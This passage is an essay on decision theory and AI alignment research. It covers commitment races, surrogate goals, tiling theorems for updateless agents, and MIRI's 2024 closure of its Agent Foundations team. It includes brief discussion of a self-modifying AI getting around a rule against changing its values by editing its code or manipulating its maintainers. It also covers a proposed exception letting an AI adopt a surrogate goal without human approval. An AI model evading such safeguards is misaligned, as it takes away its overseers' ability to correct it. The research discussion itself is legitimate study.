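No agent can do better by demanding $9 than by demanding $5, however early it commits. Under this rule, agents who sincerely disagree about what is fair can also still reach a deal. If one agent believes it deserves $6, the deal fails only about one time in six, whereas an agent that rejected every demand above $5 would never reach a deal with it.

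The rule deters only those who take it into account. DiGiovanni argues that it solves the whole problem only if almost every agent adopts it and agrees about what is fair, or if the other side reliably chooses the best response to it. An agent following the rule can hardly be sure that the other side will respond this way, since it refuses to adapt its own policy to the other side's. An opponent that committed to $9 because it expected others to give in will not discover its mistake in time. A participant in the discussion with Yudkowsky added that the opponent could apply the same rule against the agent, punishing it for insisting on $5 until it adopted the opponent's idea of fairness.

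Yudkowsky has also proposed a way to limit the damage when agents have different ideas of fairness. Each agent starts from the deal it considers fair, such as one worth 100 to each side. If the other refuses, it offers deals in which it gets 98 and the other 99, then 96 and 98, and so on. The other agent does the same, and unless their ideas of fairness are very different, they meet in between. The deal wastes a little value, but it is better than a fight, and neither side can gain by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness.

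In DiGiovanni's objection, an AI called Clippy, which has alien values, is confident that a friendly AI will back down to avoid a damaging fight. Clippy declines the procedure because agreeing to it would give the friendly AI less to fear from a disagreement, and the friendly AI might then demand more. The friendly AI could promise not to demand more if Clippy participates, but to make the promise credible, it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had declined.

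### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that makes none of them worse off, and sometimes makes some better off, whatever strategies they started with. It leaves their disagreement in place but makes the consequences less harmful. For instance, two parties about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would have. They would not have to agree on who deserves the territory.

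One early version is the surrogate goal. An agent arranges to care about something harmless as well as its real goals, so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will threaten that instead. If the threat works, the threatener does as well as before, and if it fails, carrying out the threat does less damage. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld came up with surrogate goals in unpublished work there in 2016, Tobias Baumann published the first post about them in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

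Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the general theory for people who send delegates to bargain for them and can't put probabilities on what the delegates will do. DiGiovanni and colleagues extended it to agents that have such probabilities and maximise expected utility. In their version, the programs renegotiate.

1. The program checks whether the other program also renegotiates.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both used their default strategies.
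3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, it plays its part in the improvement.
4. Otherwise it follows its default strategy.

In the meeting example, the default programs rigidly demand different slots. If both allow renegotiation to the third slot, each person gets 1 instead of 0.

Being willing to renegotiate need not weaken an agent's position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will prefer some program that renegotiates, as long as the player is certain that nobody will punish it for this and prefers renegotiation when the expected payoff is the same either way. Under similar assumptions, players are willing to renegotiate at least to the point where each gets the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would benefit one player without hurting another. In the meeting example,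 this guarantees each player 1. In Chicken, each driver is guaranteed 0, the payoff for yielding to a driver who dares, instead of −10.

The method can't guarantee more than that. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that in games like these there are always beliefs under which the players get no more than the guaranteed amount, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly. The results also assume that programs can read each other's code exactly.

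Making crashes less harmful may also encourage agents to take more risks. If renegotiation turns every crash in Chicken into a payoff of 0 each, committing to dare is worth 3p, so it is never worse than losing the race. Two drivers who would otherwise have yielded and got 1 each may now both dare and get 0. Each side therefore has reason to take part in renegotiation only if it believes that the option hasn't led the other to demand more.

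Recent work examines when agents could use these methods. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards, which matters for agents that can't read each other's code in advance. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports in its *Summer Update 2026* that it held a workshop in February on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements more likely, and published a new research agenda on the subject in April.

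According to the agenda, advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but this is not overwhelmingly likely, because an AI or its developers could rule them out by accident. Surrogate goals, for example, may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other commitments about bargaining. The agenda therefore includes tests of whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. It also gives an example in which developers take the sensible precaution of forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The suggested fix is an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human.

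## When an updateless agent would keep its own decision rule

An AI that can edit its own code, or manipulate the people who maintain it, may find a way around a rule against changing its values, so it will probably keep a safeguard only if it doesn't want to remove it. UDT's main appeal was that it seemed stable in this way. An updateless agent pays Omega without having to bind itself to do so, so it seems to have nothing to gain by changing itself.

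For more than fifteen years, nobody published a proof that UDT is stable. Demski called this "only a conjecture" in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. When Demski and colleagues set out to prove it in *Understanding Trust* (March 2025), they knew of no published theorem of this kind.

### Trust between earlier and later selves

Demski and colleagues treat an agent as a collection of moments, each of which makes one decision. One moment trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other. A decision rule tiles if earlier moments trust later ones, so that the rule repeats over time like tiles across a floor. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for people to join the project, describes the problem as a predecessor deciding whether to modify its successor.

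The definition also applies to separate agents. People trust an AI in this sense if they wouldn't want to change how it decides, and an AI trusts people if it is content to let them act, even to shut it down.

Earlier work on tiling dealt with agents that act only on what they can prove. The wiki entry *tiling agents* explains that such an agent trusts a successor by proving that the successor's conclusions will be true. If both use the same axioms, the agent has to prove, for each statement, that it is true if those axioms prove it. But by Löb's theorem, the agent could then prove every statement, including false ones. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it doesn't arise for agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not prove that such agents tile.

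### Fairness, and the theorem for UDT 1.1

No decision rule is stable everywhere, because an environment could punish agents for keeping it. A tiling theorem therefore has to assume that the environment is fair. In Yudkowsky's account, this means an agent's success may depend on what it decides but not on its other features. A fair environment could punish agents for walking east, since they could walk in another direction, but not for being written in C++.

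Demski and colleagues pair every self-modifying action with a pretence that looks the same from outside. A robot might alter its circuits with a soldering iron, or only pretend to. They turn a policy that includes self-modifications into an effective policy by replacing each self-modification with the matching pretence and writing the behaviour it would have caused directly into the policy. For example, "on Monday, rewire myself to pay Omega if the coin lands heads on Tuesday" becomes "on Monday, pretend to rewire myself, and on Tuesday pay if the coin lands heads".

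The fairness assumption is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Under this assumption, the proof for UDT 1.1 is very short.

1. Take any policy π that includes self-modification, and let eff(π) be its effective policy.
2. By fairness, E_p(u | π* = π) = E_p(u | π* = eff(π)).
3. Since eff(π) includes no self-modification, some policy without self-modification is always at least as good, and UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

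In the example, both policies are worth $450, so the agent is indifferent between them. It might still rewire itself if it breaks ties that way, but this wouldn't change how it treats Omega.

Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy in a single maximisation, so the agent never has to trust a later decision. Even if it repeats the calculation at every step, it isn't reasoning about its other selves. The theorem also doesn't satisfy what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle in 2013. They held that a tiling result should allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do, and so must trust the successor because of its general properties. Any agent that expects to become more capable has to trust its successor in this way.

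*Coherent Care* builds fairness into its definition of a decision problem. Whoever sets the problem may check what the agent's decision procedure would do in any situation, but may not read its source code. Demski also argues that the probabilities given to the agent should match what happens when that agent faces the problem.

This second condition affects a standard puzzle, the Smoking Lesion, in which a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. An agent that follows causal decision theory always smokes. If it knows this about itself, it can't believe that the statistics linking smoking to the lesion apply to it. Demski concludes that one can't consistently put this agent into the puzzle, and that its choice there doesn't count against it.

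### UDT 1.0 and the coordination assumption

UDT 1.0 looks more promising for a theorem about trust, because the agent chooses each action while uncertain about its other choices. But the agent sometimes wants to modify itself. In the game with red and green buttons, a pessimistic agent presses red because it doubts that its other self will press green. If it could press green and also rewire its other self to do the same, it would be sure of $10, so it would rewire itself.

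Demski and colleagues exclude such cases with a coordination assumption. It requires that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must look at least as good as the action the agent takes. The button example violates this assumption because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, yet each green press looks worse than a red one.

Suppose both assumptions hold and UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying action after some observation. By fairness, its effective policy is worth as much as its actual policy. By the coordination assumption, the effective policy's response to that observation must then look at least as good to the agent as the self-modifying action. But an effective policy never includes self-modification, so the agent can't strictly prefer to self-modify.

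This proof nearly assumes its conclusion. The agent trusts itself only because of what Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They wanted a proof in which the agent reaches this belief by reasoning about how it decides.

### Trusting a choice the agent can't foresee

Their third theorem comes closer. It also concerns UDT 1.0, and it relies on five assumptions.

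- Limited self-modification: a modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force it to modify itself again.
- Fine-grained fairness: modifying a response is worth as much as pretending to modify it, on the supposition that the agent would respond that way anyway.
- Faith in joint argmax (an argmax is the option with the highest value): the agent considers pairs of actions, one for the present observation and one for another. It expects to do at least as well as the best pair if it supposes only that its other action will be "whichever belongs to the best pair".
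- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the action that looks best for the other observation on its own also belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which actions this leads to.

Suppose an agent is deciding on Monday whether to rewire itself to pay Omega on Tuesday if the coin lands heads. The argument that rewiring gains it nothing goes as follows.

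1. By fine-grained fairness, rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire, on the supposition that its Tuesday self pays. That is $450.
2. The best pair of actions for Monday and Tuesday is worth at least this much, since pretending and then paying is one of the pairs.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the agent can expect at least as much from its best unmodified action on Monday if it supposes that its Tuesday action will be whichever belongs to the best pair.
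4. By action coordination, that Tuesday action is whichever one looks best on its own.
5. The agent already knows that it will take whichever action looks best, so this supposition adds nothing. Leaving itself alone is therefore worth at least $450.

The agent never has to work out what it will do on Tuesday, so the theorem fits the Vingean Principle much better than the first one. It still excludes the button game, where red looks best on its own but green belongs to the best pair. An earlier version, which Demski and colleagues put in an appendix, had the stronger requirement that the agent be certain that learning its action in one situation would never change which action was best in another. Two copies that get paid only if they choose differently don't meet that requirement.

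The most doubtful assumption is faith in joint argmax, which requires the agent to know the value of its future choice exactly or to overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A player can be sure of choosing the best move they can find without knowing whether it will win a queen or only delay defeat.

The proof needs some such assumption. Suppose the agent has found an action for Tuesday worth $300, but doubts its future judgement and expects only $250 from whatever it will choose. It would then pay up to $50 to commit to that action in advance. An agent that overestimates its future choices would see no reason to do so. The theorem therefore shows when an agent would keep its decision rule, but doesn't show that keeping it would be wise.

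### Whether an earlier self shares its successor's correlations

A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay thought the tiling conjecture was probably false. UDT considers what an agent's choice indicates about other agents, and a later decision may correlate with different facts than an earlier one. The commenter compared a person deciding how to program an AI with the superintelligence it becomes a thousand years later. The person's decision probably correlates mostly with those of other humans and evolved species, and the superintelligence's mostly with those of other superintelligences.

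An example with invented numbers shows how this could make an agent want to bind its successor. Suppose cooperating with distant superintelligences lowers the agent's utility by 1, and their cooperation raises it by 10. The later self expects the others to cooperate with probability 0.8 if it cooperates and 0.3 if it refuses. It cooperates, because it values cooperating at 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 and refusing at 0.3 × 10 = 3. The earlier self foresees this, but it gives the others an 80% chance of cooperating whether or not it interferes, because they don't reason as the earlier self does. It therefore values leaving its successor free at 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 and forcing it to refuse at 0.8 × 10 = 8.

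Fine-grained fairness excludes this case. It requires that forcing the successor to refuse have the same value as supposing that the successor chooses to refuse, but here the values are 8 and 3.

Demski replied that the question is when a theory tiles, since every tiling result depends on assumptions. One such assumption is that an action has the same correlations as an earlier decision to enforce it. Demski considered this a big assumption but expected to need one like it. The commenter agreed that it would probably defeat the counterexample, but wouldn't generally rely on it in practice. Demski would also count it as a success if UDT failed to tile without the assumption but still chose its successor sensibly. That standard seems reasonable, but it gives up the original claim that an updateless agent would have no reason to change its decision rule.

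### Resolute choice

Philosophers and economists have studied the same problem without self-modifying machines. They distinguish three ways to deal with knowing that one's preferences will change. Suppose an agent hears about Omega's game on Monday and can spend $50 on a contract that forces it to pay on Tuesday.

| Kind of chooser | What it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to pay, ignores the chance that it will change its mind, and refuses on Tuesday | $0 |
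| Sophisticated | Foresees that it would refuse, and buys the contract | $400 |
| Resolute | Plans to pay, and pays without a contract | $450 |

In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, the economists Hey and Lotito found that most participants in their experiment were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute. Very few were sophisticated, although an updateful agent that understands itself would be.

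The philosopher Edward McClennen, who championed resolute choice, argued in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993) that people can often gain by treating shared rules as real constraints. Under the standard theory of rational choice, they can treat a rule only as a "maxim", so they end up with a second-best outcome. In the example, the sophisticated agent loses $50 because it can't rely on its own plan.

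UDT resembles resolute choice but requires more. In Nesov's version of the mugging, the agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed, so it has no earlier plan to keep. An updateless agent follows the plan it *would* have made. One can extend resolute choice to cover such hypothetical plans, but one can't defend the extension by appealing to the value of keeping one's resolutions, because the agent never made any.

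### Decision theories that recommend themselves

The philosopher Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision problem. A theory is self-recommending if an agent using it to choose among decision theories could choose that same theory. Self-recommendation is close to tiling, but it concerns the choice of a whole theory, whereas a tiling theorem considers particular modifications an agent could make.

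Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, made the test more precise. A theory can't be expected to recommend itself to everyone. Someone who expects to forget how a coin landed would rather be committed to betting on the side that came up, and an alcoholic might prefer a policy of going to the bar and not drinking, if they would stick to it. Meacham therefore limited the test to agents who expect to update properly, keep the same values and almost certainly follow the theory. Even for these agents, the two leading updateful theories fail the test.

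Evidential decision theory fails in the transparent Newcomb problem, where its followers take both boxes and so usually find the large one empty. It also does badly in Frank Arntzenius's betting example, which Meacham discusses. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the agent will win it.

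If the agent hears that it will win, it bets on the Red Sox because it prefers to win $2. If it hears that it will lose, it again bets on the Red Sox because it prefers to lose $1. It expects to lose $7 over the series, whereas it would expect to gain $7 by always betting on the Yankees. Before the first announcement, the agent would choose to commit to betting on the Yankees every time.

Causal decision theory gets this example right but fails in Satan's Apple. Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, within two minutes. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses 10. Taking each piece makes her better off whatever she does with the rest, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Following a rule to stop after a hundred pieces would have given her almost 1.

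*On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) applies a similar test to rivals of expected utility theory. The agent knows that it will face a choice between two options but not which choice, and it uses each theory's own standard to decide which theory to rely on. Expected utility theory recommends itself, but Lara Buchak's theory, which gives extra weight to risk, does not. Pettigrew had already argued this about Buchak's theory in the blog post *Self-recommending decision theories* (2022). Nearly all the rules Pettigrew tested for agents with a range of probabilities instead of a single one also fail to recommend themselves.

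These results don't contradict Meacham's, because Pettigrew assumes that the agent's choice has no bearing on the state of the world, which excludes cases with predictors like Omega.

Passing the test does little to recommend a theory. Pettigrew notes that a theory permitting every option would pass. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, also passes. Every theory has the same worst case, a problem where every option is worth nothing, so maximin doesn't rank any other theory above itself.

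### Whether instability is a fault

Pettigrew argues that a theory that fails the test can't be correct. If everything it implies about what is rational were correct, it could never be irrational for an ideal agent to use it. Yet the theory implies that using it is irrational.

This argument is persuasive when the agent's theory affects only its choices. When somebody is predicting the agent, using a theory can have other effects. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper defended causal decision theory by arguing that if a predictor richly rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich. In their view, an agent might do better by becoming irrational, and the correct theory could imply this. Demski and colleagues would still call Omega fair, because it responds to what the agent would do, not to how the agent thinks.

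Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne offered another defence in 2004, arguing that a theory isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham calls this the Binding Principle and shows that if one accepts it, both evidential and causal decision theory are self-recommending in the relevant cases. Eve, for example, would bind herself to stop eating. Meacham rejects the principle, comparing it to earlier attempts to rescue decision theories by appealing to acts that may not be available to the agent.

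Some philosophers also deny that an agent must be consistent over time. As Pettigrew explains, they regard each decision as made by a different self, or time-slice. Two strangers can bet on opposite sides of a match and be certain to lose money between them, though neither was foolish. Similarly, an agent that has seen heads may have no duty to pay for the benefit of a self that would have seen tails. Pettigrew's test avoids this objection because it needs only one later decision.

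*Coherent Care* replies that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose. An animal's skin, teeth and heart all serve the same animal, and good advice to an agent shouldn't set its parts against each other. But Demski concedes that this needn't lead to UDT. An agent might be uncertain about its values in a way that makes the coin's real outcome matter to it. It could then refuse Omega without conflict between its parts.

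The time-slice view makes it hard to show that an unstable agent is irrational, but instability is still a practical problem for the agent's designers. Even if the Binding Principle excuses an updateful theory, an AI that followed the theory would bind itself if it could, and its designers would then have to understand whatever rule it had adopted.

### What bounded agents still need

Demski and colleagues describe their theorems, which establish little about agents with limited time to think, as mathematical sketches. The agent in the third theorem has to estimate the results of its own estimates, so its prior must assign probabilities to statements about itself. Paul Christiano and others showed in 2013 how to do this without contradiction, but no computer could run their system. A logical inductor handles some of this self-reference, but the extra conditions it would need to support UDT,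 including a completed version of Bayesian Logical Induction, remain conjectural.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* deals with the chess problem by allowing the agent to misjudge its future choice. If the agent undervalues that choice by at most ε, it never prefers a self-modification by more than ε, because the rest of the proof doesn't magnify the error. Mistakes about which action is best add errors in the same way. Under the manuscript's assumptions, all these errors shrink to zero on average as the agent learns.

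The average temptation can go to zero even if the agent is still strongly tempted on rare occasions, such as at its 10th, 100th and 1,000th decisions, and so on. This guarantee is therefore weaker than it sounds, because a single permanent modification may end the agent's commitment to its rule.

The manuscript's main version also assumes that the agent's action in one situation gives it no evidence about its action in another. In the manuscript's example of what can happen without this assumption, one action is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does elsewhere, and another is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better in both cases. But if the agent associates the first action with the bad case and the second with the good one, it compares 0.2 with 0.8 and chooses the worse action. The assumption prevents this mistake, but it also removes many of the correlations between the agent's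 choices that made coordination difficult.

Communication might help with coordination, since the button presser goes wrong only because neither self can rely on what the other will do. Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems by letting instances of UDT communicate (Demski 2025, *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*). Demski's first informal proof was wrong, and several attempts at a formal version followed.

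The limit of one changed response per modification is also severe. Demski and colleagues expect that they can relax it, but that some limit will remain for an agent that learns from experience. A permanent change affects infinitely many later decisions. At any finite time the agent has seen the results of only some of them, so it can't learn by trial whether the change was good.

The theorems also give the trusting self and the trusted self the same prior and utility function. People and AIs may not even share concepts. Demski wants to study agents whose concepts change from one decision to the next, because this matters for trust between humans and AIs. He notes in *Coherent Care* that UDT's need for a prior looks like an especially serious drawback in this setting. One possible remedy is for the agent to keep its prior alongside its current beliefs and revise both, which would be a form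 of open-minded updatelessness.

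## MIRI's withdrawal and the two years that followed

Demski and colleagues published their tiling theorems nine months after MIRI closed the team Demski had worked on. By then MIRI had been moving away from this kind of research, on and off, since about 2017.

### How MIRI's priorities changed

MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky, one of the founders, decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the problem of making such AI safe. In 2013, after some years of building a community around the problem, it made Agent Foundations its main focus. Agent Foundations is mathematical and conceptual research into what it means to reason, choose and pursue goals, and it includes decision theory.

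In early 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to new projects that involved more engineering, and it kept much of this work private. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, outlined the project he had been most excited about. It was an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that didn't rely on gradient descent, the method of gradual adjustment that trains today's neural networks. Soares wrote that it had "largely failed". MIRI announced in its *December 2020 Newsletter* that it would scale back the new projects and look for other approaches.

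Those cuts didn't apply to Agent Foundations, which MIRI was still pursuing, but decision theory was no longer prominent in its publications. The public research MIRI found most interesting that year was infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames, a mathematical way of describing the boundary between an agent and its environment (MIRI 2020).

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and supported Agent Foundations on a smaller scale. Its leaders then changed their minds for two reasons. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were more capable than some of them had expected, which suggested less time was left for research. Politicians and the public also took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. In autumn 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away artificial general intelligence was, and the median answer was nine.

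In January 2024 MIRI announced a strategy with three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, public communication, and research. It expected to give research a lower priority than the other two. One staff member disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was what MIRI could do better than others in the medium to long term. The staff member wanted more research to support regulation, and thought MIRI's experience with Agent Foundations could help.

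### The departure and MIRI's reasons

MIRI announced the end of the Agent Foundations team on 14 June 2024, in its *June 2024 Newsletter*. Garrabrant and the other members would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI. But MIRI explained that as AI advanced, the two had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes".

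MIRI withdrew because it judged that the work would take too long. It praised the team's "stellar work" and didn't argue that UDT was mistaken or that any of its open problems was hopeless. One reader asked for a post-mortem of the whole programme, which might have shown which lines of research MIRI thought had failed and which had only been too slow.

MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or using fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and manages donations for a group that isn't a charity itself. Under fiscal sponsorship, the team would have become independent and had its own restricted funds, like the research group AI Impacts. The leaders concluded that "parting ways made the most sense", and the newsletter gives no reason for rejecting the alternatives.

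MIRI probably didn't stop funding the work for lack of money. In a status update later that year, MIRI (2024) expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and finish the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two more years. MIRI also repeated the argument about time, writing that alignment research there and elsewhere had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

### The debate over the decision

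Several readers of the newsletter thought the decision fitted badly with MIRI's own strategy. A pause in AI development is useful because people can do something with the extra time, and one commenter asked why MIRI wouldn't at least sponsor research on problems it believed somebody had to solve. (The same commenter asked how Garrabrant and Demski were going to eat.)

Soares and Yudkowsky's partial answer was that humans should find ways to enhance their own intelligence before trying to align smarter-than-human AI. The enhanced people could then work on alignment. The commenter had anticipated this, and replied that the enhanced people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible.

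Another critic wanted MIRI to maximise the length of any delay multiplied by the rate of progress in alignment. If a pause lasts ten years and the field makes two important discoveries a year, it makes 20 in total. Halving the rate of discovery would reduce that to ten, as would cutting the pause to five years. The critic thought that working only for a pause made sense if the pause would be almost complete and almost indefinite, and saw no clear way to get such a pause.

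A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but its leaders didn't have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it. The staff member still thought it was good that the work existed. MIRI was open to projects that would be valuable either with a pause or without one, whether or not they were about alignment. The reply gave no examples, and another commenter asked what sort of alignment work would qualify.

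The reply leaves a gap in MIRI's reasoning. If dangerous AI is nine years away, a theory that takes thirty years to develop will arrive too late. But MIRI was campaigning for a halt that might provide those thirty years. Its decision makes sense if its leaders thought that a long halt was unlikely without their full attention, or that today's theories would save very little work for more intelligent successors. The newsletter doesn't argue for either view, though either may be true.

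Another objection was that the theory should be ready in case AI systems became good enough to help with it. One commenter had drafted an open letter that made this argument and urged MIRI to keep the team, but decided not to publish it after talking to the researchers. The commenter now believed the researchers would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and set their own agenda, than in one that had little hope for their work. Someone else added that donors who disliked MIRI's politics might fund the research once it was separate.

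MIRI may also have had less reason to hurry over decision theory than its early interest in the subject suggests. By 2018 Yudkowsky thought designers could plausibly use causal decision theory for a first powerful AI if it had a limited task, thought only about a limited range of things and couldn't freely modify itself. He believed more ambitious systems would need a better theory. An agent with a better theory could refuse any split of $10 that gave it less than $9.99, and a causal decision theory agent would accept the remaining cent. He argued that the causal decision theory agent couldn't escape this by rewriting itself, because it wouldn't see how its choice of successor could affect a refusal the other agent had already settled on. A critic replied that if no other such AI existed yet, the first one could secure its position before it had anyone to bargain with.

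### Where the researchers went

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Demski reported having been out of work for a little over a month. The discussions that led to the team's closure had taken up much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year. Demski had since searched for jobs and applied for grants, but neither had yet produced any funding.

Demski set up a page on Patreon, where supporters can pledge a monthly sum, but didn't expect it to become the main source of income. Commenters pointed out that paying a salary would take hundreds of supporters at the highest existing tier. They urged Demski to add more expensive tiers, and somebody promptly signed up for $500.

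People inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to go on with much the same research, so Demski planned to continue with tiling. The larger change Demski wanted was to work in public. Years of secrecy had been wearing, and Demski had never clearly seen how the results would do any good. People at MIRI had always had an idea that "if we came up with something sufficiently good, something would happen". Demski also thought that secrecy slowed the research, because nobody outside could respond to it, and planned to write more and to open some research calls to the public.

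Meanwhile, the commenter who had drafted the open letter was trying to arrange fiscal sponsorship for the team. In the discussion of the newsletter, the commenter expected this to work for most members, but the team hadn't settled on a leader or a common agenda. The most likely short-term arrangement was an umbrella organisation for individual researchers. Another participant thought this was also the best option, and that the researchers shouldn't try too hard to agree on an agenda.

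A year later the money was going to separate projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs a process that advises the investor Jaan Tallinn on donations. For its 2025 round, SFF (2025) listed these grants among its recommendations:

| Recipient | Recommended amount |
|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) | $244,000 |
| Research led by James Payor | $202,000 |
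| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | $140,000 |

Together they come to $1.18 million, about 3.4% of the $34.3 million recommended in the round, and not all of that $1.18 million was for decision theory. Sam Eisenstat, who devised Bayesian Logical Induction, was recommended a large sum by the standards of the field, but neither Demski nor Garrabrant appears on the list by name. MIRI itself received a recommendation for $1.6 million, most of it a promise to match other donations.

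MIRI was also due to receive half of Eisenstat's grant on the programme's behalf, so it handled money for this kind of research even after deciding not to sponsor the team. Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, were among the six evaluators on the track that recommended $251,000 of Eisenstat's grant. The published figures don't show how each evaluator rated it.

### AFFINE

AFFINE's grants provided $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design. In 2026 it also began training newcomers, with a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty participants. Demski and Kosoy were among the mentors.

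The organisers describe the event in *AFFINE a retrospective* (2026). They believe that nobody has yet stated the central problems of alignment satisfactorily, and that funders push newcomers towards smaller questions that produce quick results. They therefore told participants not to aim for results. Participants taught one another, used an app to find people who could explain a topic, and spent much of their time at whiteboards. On average, they rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10. That is a good score, but it is weak evidence of whether the seminar will lead to better theories, and the organisers warn against relying on such numbers.

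The sessions that the retrospective describes include a talk on problems with expected utility theory and one by Demski on how optimising a measure can go wrong. None is about UDT. AFFINE is best seen as a way to find people who might later work on problems like UDT's.

It also had very little money. On Manifund's *AFFINE event prep* page, the core team of three asked for two months of minimum-wage pay to prepare a second seminar, planned for January. They hoped eventually to start a longer fellowship, build a permanent hub and support several research organisations. The nonprofit Resolution announced its own Agent Foundations team around the start of September 2026.

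According to the retrospective, Demski found that Claude 4.8 made it newly possible to "just keep going and keep making progress". The organisers expect AI to improve fastest at precisely stated problems with checkable answers, and to help much less with finding the right questions.

If they are right, AI will help much more with some of UDT's problems than with others. Whether any logical inductor meets all the conditions that Demski and colleagues want is a precise question, or close to one. Somebody still has to decide what would count as an answer to the questions of which prior an agent should have and which facts it should be updateless about. AI systems can do more with a well-posed problem, which supports the argument for having the theory ready. But faster AI also shortens the time in which the results would be useful, which was MIRI's reason for giving up on them.

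### What the closure stopped

Research on UDT continued after the closure, although a group of researchers lost their salaries. Demski published the defence of open-minded UDT later that year, and in 2025 Garrabrant was still suggesting improvements to the tiling theorems.

Published work on logical updatelessness had slowed long before MIRI withdrew. Garrabrant's two obstacles, average decision theory and policy selection all date from 2016 or 2017, about when MIRI was moving its effort elsewhere. Soto and Demski built the next substantial construction in 2023, and Soto's fellowship came from PIBBSS. MIRI's change of direction may explain part of this gap, but the problems had also become harder once the obvious constructions had failed, and secrecy at MIRI may have kept some work unpublished.

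Research on commitment races depended less on MIRI. Demski contributed some of the early ideas, but researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk developed open-minded updatelessness and much of the theory of safe Pareto improvements. They kept their jobs and funding when MIRI left the field.

Dai had also left decision theory before the closure, but for a different reason, and by September 2023 had turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. Dai has since argued that any decision theory people come up with may have flaws that other agents can exploit, so it would be better to build AI that is good enough at philosophy to find and fix them. An AI that was bad at philosophy might make subtle mistakes, such as weakening its bargaining position by simulating a rival for too long. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses whether people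 must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI's answers about the long-term future.

In the 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai also suggested that MIRI might have interested more academic philosophers by saying that this line of thought had made decision theory more puzzling, instead of promoting functional decision theory, its own variant of UDT, as a clear advance. Dai then decided that this criticism was probably unfair, having raised no objection when MIRI sent drafts for comment, and recalled that UDT had looked like a clear advance in the early days.

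In the comments, Kosoy disagreed that most of Dai's problems were "wide open". She thought they all came down to two tasks. The first was dealing with an awkward restriction that infra-Bayesian physicalism places on what an agent can value. The second was completing an unpublished theory of "infra-Bayesian haggling", in which each agent first demands its best possible outcome, then gradually lowers its demand until some group of agents can guarantee what its members demand. Under this theory, two very similar agents playing Chicken would end up taking turns yielding if both preferred that to yielding every time.

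Kosoy first wrote that such agents always reach efficient outcomes, but withdrew the claim during the discussion. Sufficiently different agents can both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and with three or more players even identical agents may reach inefficient outcomes. Dai found some of this plausible but still considered most of the problems wide open. In Dai's experience, new problems usually appear when a philosophical problem seems close to a solution.

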